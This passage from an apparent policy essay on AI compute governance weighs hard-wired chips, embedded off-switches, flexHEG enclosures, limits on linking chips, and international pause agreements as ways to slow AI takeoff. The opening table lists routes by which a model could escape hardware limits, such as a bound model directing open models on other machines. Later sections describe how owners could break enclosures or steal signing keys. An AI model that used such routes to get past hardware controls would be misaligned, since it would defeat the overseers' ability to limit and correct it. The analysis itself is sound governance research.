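| All chips general-purpose | Up to 20-fold | As fast as factories add to the world's stock, which roughly tripled in 2025 | There is no hardware limit to defeat; only contracts, security and the value of the chips' other work hold the model back |
| Inference chips dedicated, training chips general-purpose | Up to 10-fold | New GPUs as they arrive; hard-wired chips 8–10 months after the weights are final | Running the successor on training chips, or choosing inference chips that accept any language model |
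| Nearly all chips dedicated, 10% general-purpose | Up to 2-fold | 6–8 months for more of the same hard-wired chip, 8–10 months for a new model, about 2.5 years for a new architecture | An algorithm efficient enough for the remaining GPUs, a stockpile of finished chips, or a bound model that directs open models on other machines |

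## Would developers adopt dedicated hardware, and could states require it?

Developers have little reason to bind their models to dedicated hardware for safety, because most of the benefit would go to other people. They might still do it to save money. Governments could require it, but they would have to decide what to do about the general-purpose chips that companies already own.

### When a fixed chip pays for itself

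A hard-wired chip can make each answer cheaper, but it becomes worthless when nobody wants its model any more. Suppose a company needs a certain amount of inference. GPUs for the job cost $100 million, last five years, and need $10 million a year for electricity and space. Hard-wired chips that do the same work cost a tenth as much to buy and to run, but the company replaces them every year to get a newer model. In millions of dollars, the costs over five years are

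GPUs: 100 + (5 × 10) = 150

Hard-wired chips: (5 × 10) + (5 × 1) = 55.

The hard-wired chips cost about a third as much. They would lose their advantage only if the company had to replace them about every four months.

This result depends on the low purchase price. If the hard-wired chips cost as much as the GPUs and saved only on running costs, the company would spend $505 million on them over five years. To break even while replacing the chips every year, the company could pay no more than 29% of what the GPUs cost for each set. Taalas's HC1 is probably much cheaper to make than a GPU, because it uses an older manufacturing process and needs no separate high-speed memory. Taalas also said the chip uses a tenth as much power as an H200, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). But by the earlier estimate, a hard-wired chip serves only about as many users as a GPU, so nearly all of a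 tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper chips and lower power use.

The example also assumes that the same work always takes the same amount of compute, but newer models can often do it with less. A GPU owner can load a more efficient model immediately and use the spare chips for something else. A hard-wired chip's model is about nine months old when the chip enters service and 21 months old when the company replaces it. If models become three times as efficient each year, the GPU cost of that year's work falls from $30 million to about $8 million, compared with $11 million for the hard-wired chips. The two options cost the same if models become about 2.3 times as efficient each year.

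Nobody knows exactly how fast inference will improve. Barnett cites estimates of at least a threefold gain each year, but those are for training. If inference improves even threefold a year, replacing the chips yearly isn't often enough to make hard-wiring worthwhile in this example. Hard-wired chips therefore make most sense for jobs where an old model remains good enough, such as understanding spoken commands in a car. The leading models, which matter most for takeoff, are the hardest to justify hard-wiring because they go out of date fastest.

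### What companies are buying

AMD's purchase of Taalas is the best evidence that a large company sees a market for hard-wired models. AMD announced the agreement on August 6 (AMD, 2026) and completed the purchase on November 17. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional (박, 2026). Even without the conditional part, AMD paid about seven times the $219 million that Taalas had raised from investors.

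But AMD intends to sell the technology alongside its Instinct GPUs, and its orders for GPUs are much larger. In July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of Instinct GPUs to train and serve Claude. At the earlier ratio of a little over one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, two gigawatts would support about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. Newer chips probably do more with the same power. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that using varied hardware lets the company "map the right workloads to the right hardware". A developer that values this freedom is unlikely to commit most of its compute to chips that run only one model.

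OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, isn't tied to one model either. OpenAI said in June that engineering samples were already running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of its own models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tested the chip on models from three developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's latest open model) and that it outperformed chips from NVIDIA and others. OpenAI still depends heavily on NVIDIA and expects to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, with more in 2027. It is already developing a second version.

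Most other custom AI chips are programmable too, including Google's TPUs, which according to Epoch AI are the main reason Google had more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. The fact that AI companies are designing their own chips is therefore not evidence that they are binding models to hardware.

Almost all of the world's AI compute seems to be programmable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon in its sales data. All of these chips can run many models, so Epoch AI's count of 20 million H100-equivalents includes no hard-wired chips. If one hard-wired chip does about as much work as an H100, 200,000 of them would equal 1% of that total. Taalas has announced nothing close to that number, and its first product was a test chip.

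### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips can also influence the kinds of AI that researchers develop. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. The basic methods for training neural networks existed by the 1980s, but the networks ran slowly on the processors of the time. They became much more practical when researchers started using GPUs, chips developed for video games. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

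An idea can also lose out because it suits existing chips poorly. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, need operations that AI chips handle badly. Researchers' programs for them ran slowly, which made it hard to find out how well the design could work at a larger scale.

Chips that run only transformers would strengthen this effect. A researcher with a different architecture could test it on only a small share of the world's machines, and a company that had spent billions on transformer chips would have reason to keep improving transformers. Models can also influence chip design. OpenAI used its plans for future models when it designed Jalapeño, and will presumably want later models to run well on the chips it has bought.

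This would delay a capability jump that depends on a new architecture and give safety researchers longer to study the kind of model that everybody is using. However, if researchers neglected a better architecture for years, its eventual discovery might cause a larger jump, because there would be more compute by then and more of the improvement would come at once. The delay probably won't be long while the leading developers keep hundreds of thousands of GPUs for research.

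### Writing a rule

If developers won't voluntarily tie their leading models to dedicated hardware, a government could require it. The government would first have to define which chips companies may sell. Chips that fix only a model's architecture would do little to stop reallocation, so the rule would have to require chips that fix the weights too.

Even that is hard to define. A hard-wired chip still needs some rewritable memory, and it needs circuits that multiply two changing numbers, because a transformer compares each new token with the earlier ones. A designer could enlarge both until the chip could run other models reasonably well. The government would need to limit the size of each, and engineers would look for designs that stayed just within the limits.

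It would also have to decide who may own general-purpose chips. A complete ban isn't realistic, because developers need them for training and scientists use them for many other things. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing time from large data centres instead. This would keep most chips in a few places that governments can monitor. But at the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest owners had 29% of AI compute, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, which is 58 times as many as a training run with 100,000 GPUs would use.

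Inspectors would then need to tell permitted chips from forbidden ones. They could try to load a different model onto a chip, but one with a hidden programmable mode might pass this test. A more reliable method is to take some chips apart and photograph their circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends this for finding secret changes to a chip's design. If 1% of a large shipment were secretly programmable, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one programmable chip. The inspectors would destroy all 300, an acceptable loss from a shipment of 100,000.

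Inspecting the factories would be easier than checking chips after sale, because very few factories make advanced AI chips. But the masks used to make a hard-wired chip contain the model's weights, so an inspector who examined them closely enough to check the design could also copy the model. A country would be very reluctant to show a rival the masks for its best model.

### The chips people already own

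A rule that covered only new chips would leave the old ones in use. Suppose that companies could sell only hard-wired AI chips from now on and that total AI compute kept tripling each year. Programmable chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two, but their number would fall only as chips broke. A million GPUs could still be available for a model that needed them. Barnett also warns that countries expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips beforehand. A ban on general-purpose chips could prompt the same stockpiling, which would create a compute overhang just before the ban took effect.

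Consumer hardware is even harder to control. Rules about AI chips usually ignore ordinary processors because specialised chips can be up to a thousand times as efficient for AI, but that advantage partly depends on the algorithm. In 2019, Anshumali Shrivastava's laboratory published SLIDE, a training method for networks in which each input activates only a few units. SLIDE uses a quick search to find the units likely to respond and calculates only their activity. On one task, an ordinary 44-core processor using SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times as fast as an NVIDIA V100, a leading AI chip at the time. Later work with Intel increased the advantage to as much as seven times.

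SLIDE has not replaced GPUs. It works only when few units respond to each input, and it may not suit very large models. Other researchers didn't adopt it widely in the following years, whereas the transformer spread through most of AI research in about three years. This may be because nearly everyone already had GPUs and software for them, as Hooker's argument would suggest, or because SLIDE is less useful for most problems. In either case, no government could ban ordinary processors, which can run any AI program, however slowly.

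Gaming cards are a more immediate problem, because they are GPUs and already run open models. Barnett thinks controlling AI through its hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Requiring dedicated hardware in data centres wouldn't help in that case.

### Programmable chips with built-in limits

Most proposals for controlling AI hardware would keep chips programmable but restrict their use. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares this to the security features of mobile phones, which can block unapproved operating systems and make a phone useless to a thief. Such a chip could run many models, but only under conditions someone else sets.

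The most adaptable proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the guarantee processor as a supervisor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. It could report how the owner was using the chip without revealing the owner's data, or block uses that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the compute for one training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says governments and companies should be able to update the checks as AI changes.

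FlexHEGs could also bind a model to particular machines. The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights before they left the device, so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them. The developer could extend this hardware lock to more chips, but an agreement could require it to get a regulator's permission first. If it worked, this would probably be a better way to bind a model than wiring in the weights, because the developer could still replace a faulty model.

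But nobody has built a complete flexHEG. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who might be a government with years to work on it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that engineers might add some of the functions to existing chips, but that most older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. The flexibility is also a weakness, because whoever controls the updates could relax the rules in a day.

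Petrie's embedded off-switch is simpler and aims to be much harder to remove. It consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in different parts of an AI chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data. It works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends this number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
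3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance, which is zero whenever the chip is switched on.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops its part of the chip when nothing is left.

Only the authoriser has the secret key, so an attacker can't extract it from the chip. The attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Someone trying to unlock 10,000 such chips would have to disable most of their 100 million blocks. Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret, well-funded group from doing this, and treats a government attack as a more ambitious test.

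Petrie has published a detailed design, but no chip contains it yet. Anyone who stole the signing key could unlock all the chips that used it. To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties and giving different batches of chips different keys. Someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could also disable the chips permanently, so the authoriser would need backups.

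An off-switch limits total use without distinguishing between models, so a developer with a valid licence could move all its chips from an old model to a new one. If licences lasted one day, the authoriser could stop the new model a day later by refusing to renew them, as long as it knew about the change. This could make a sudden gain in compute very short, but would not prevent it.

Other proposals limit how many chips can work together. Under a design called a fixed set, each chip could exchange data quickly with a small group of approved chips and only slowly with any others. Aguirre proposes a similar design in which the hardware enforces a list of permitted connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates limits inside the chip as speculative because no such chips exist, but rates limiting cluster size through external equipment as feasible in the near term.

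Limits on linking chips would mainly make training harder, because inference needs fast links only among the few chips that hold each copy of a model. A developer with 100,000 of the newest GPUs in separate groups of 72 could still run Kimi K2.6 on nearly all of them.

| Measure | Maturity | Main weakness | Effect on switching chips to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired chips | Taalas has a working test chip for a small model | The model goes out of date, and existing GPUs remain | Prevents it on those chips |
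| FlexHEG | Concept | Owners may break the enclosure, and most older chips lack it | Could require permission for each model |
| Embedded off-switch | Detailed design, but no chip | A stolen key unlocks many chips | Can end it when a licence expires |
| Linking limits | Speculative inside chips; feasible soon with external equipment | Small groups of chips can still run many copies | Little, unless one copy needs a very large cluster |

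All of these measures need new hardware, except external limits on clusters and some partial versions of the others. Petrie, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that new AI chips usually take years to design and manufacture, and that replacing the old ones takes longer. Aguirre, more optimistic, thinks current AI chips have the features needed for a first version of hardware controls. That version would presumably be easier to break.

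### Limits that countries agree on

A government that restricted only its own developers could leave them behind foreign competitors, so most serious proposals involve an international agreement. These proposals would generally limit how much compute developers use or how they use it, while leaving the chips programmable.

Aguirre's 2025 proposal would cap each AI system at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for inference. It would also require regular permission from a remote "governor" to use any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second. That is about 1,000 chips, if each peaks at 10^15 operations per second. The inference cap equals the peak speed of 100,000 such chips. In the earlier example, a cluster that size could run a million copies of a model, so the cap alone would still allow a very large and sudden increase in compute.

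The training cap also looks high now, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than a tenth as much compute. Aguirre counts compute more strictly than usual, including what went into preparing the training data and into any larger model that taught the new one. This addresses distillation, which binding a model to hardware does not address. But Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms may require a lower cap over time. If efficiency tripled each year, after about four years developers could do with 10^27 operations what takes 10^29 today.

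Researchers proposed an agreement in 2025 that Barnett develops further in 2026. It would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Governments would ban training above a certain amount of compute and restrict research that made this limit less effective, but people could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous. Inspectors would therefore need to distinguish inference from training. Barnett says the tools for this must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by governments.

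Hard-wired chips could make part of the inspectors' job much easier, because these chips can't train a model. A country could install as many as it liked for its hospitals or schools without giving its researchers more compute. Inspectors would still have to check that the chips were what they appeared to be, but they wouldn't need to watch every program that ran on them.

This could be particularly useful during a long pause. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035, and resume in 2040. The paper models such a pause and finds that it becomes harder to maintain as compute grows. At the start, a country that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. Because this leaves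 the other side less time to respond, both countries have to monitor each other more closely, which in the main example becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

If the countries installed only hard-wired chips during the pause, the compute available for secret research would stop growing, and the catch-up time should shrink much more slowly. The chips would also become more economical, because a company with no newer models to buy could keep them for five years if they lasted that long. In the earlier example, it would spend $15 million instead of $150 million on GPUs. Dedicated hardware would be cheapest when governments had already stopped the leading models from improving, and in that case the agreement would be causing most of the slowdown in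 takeoff.
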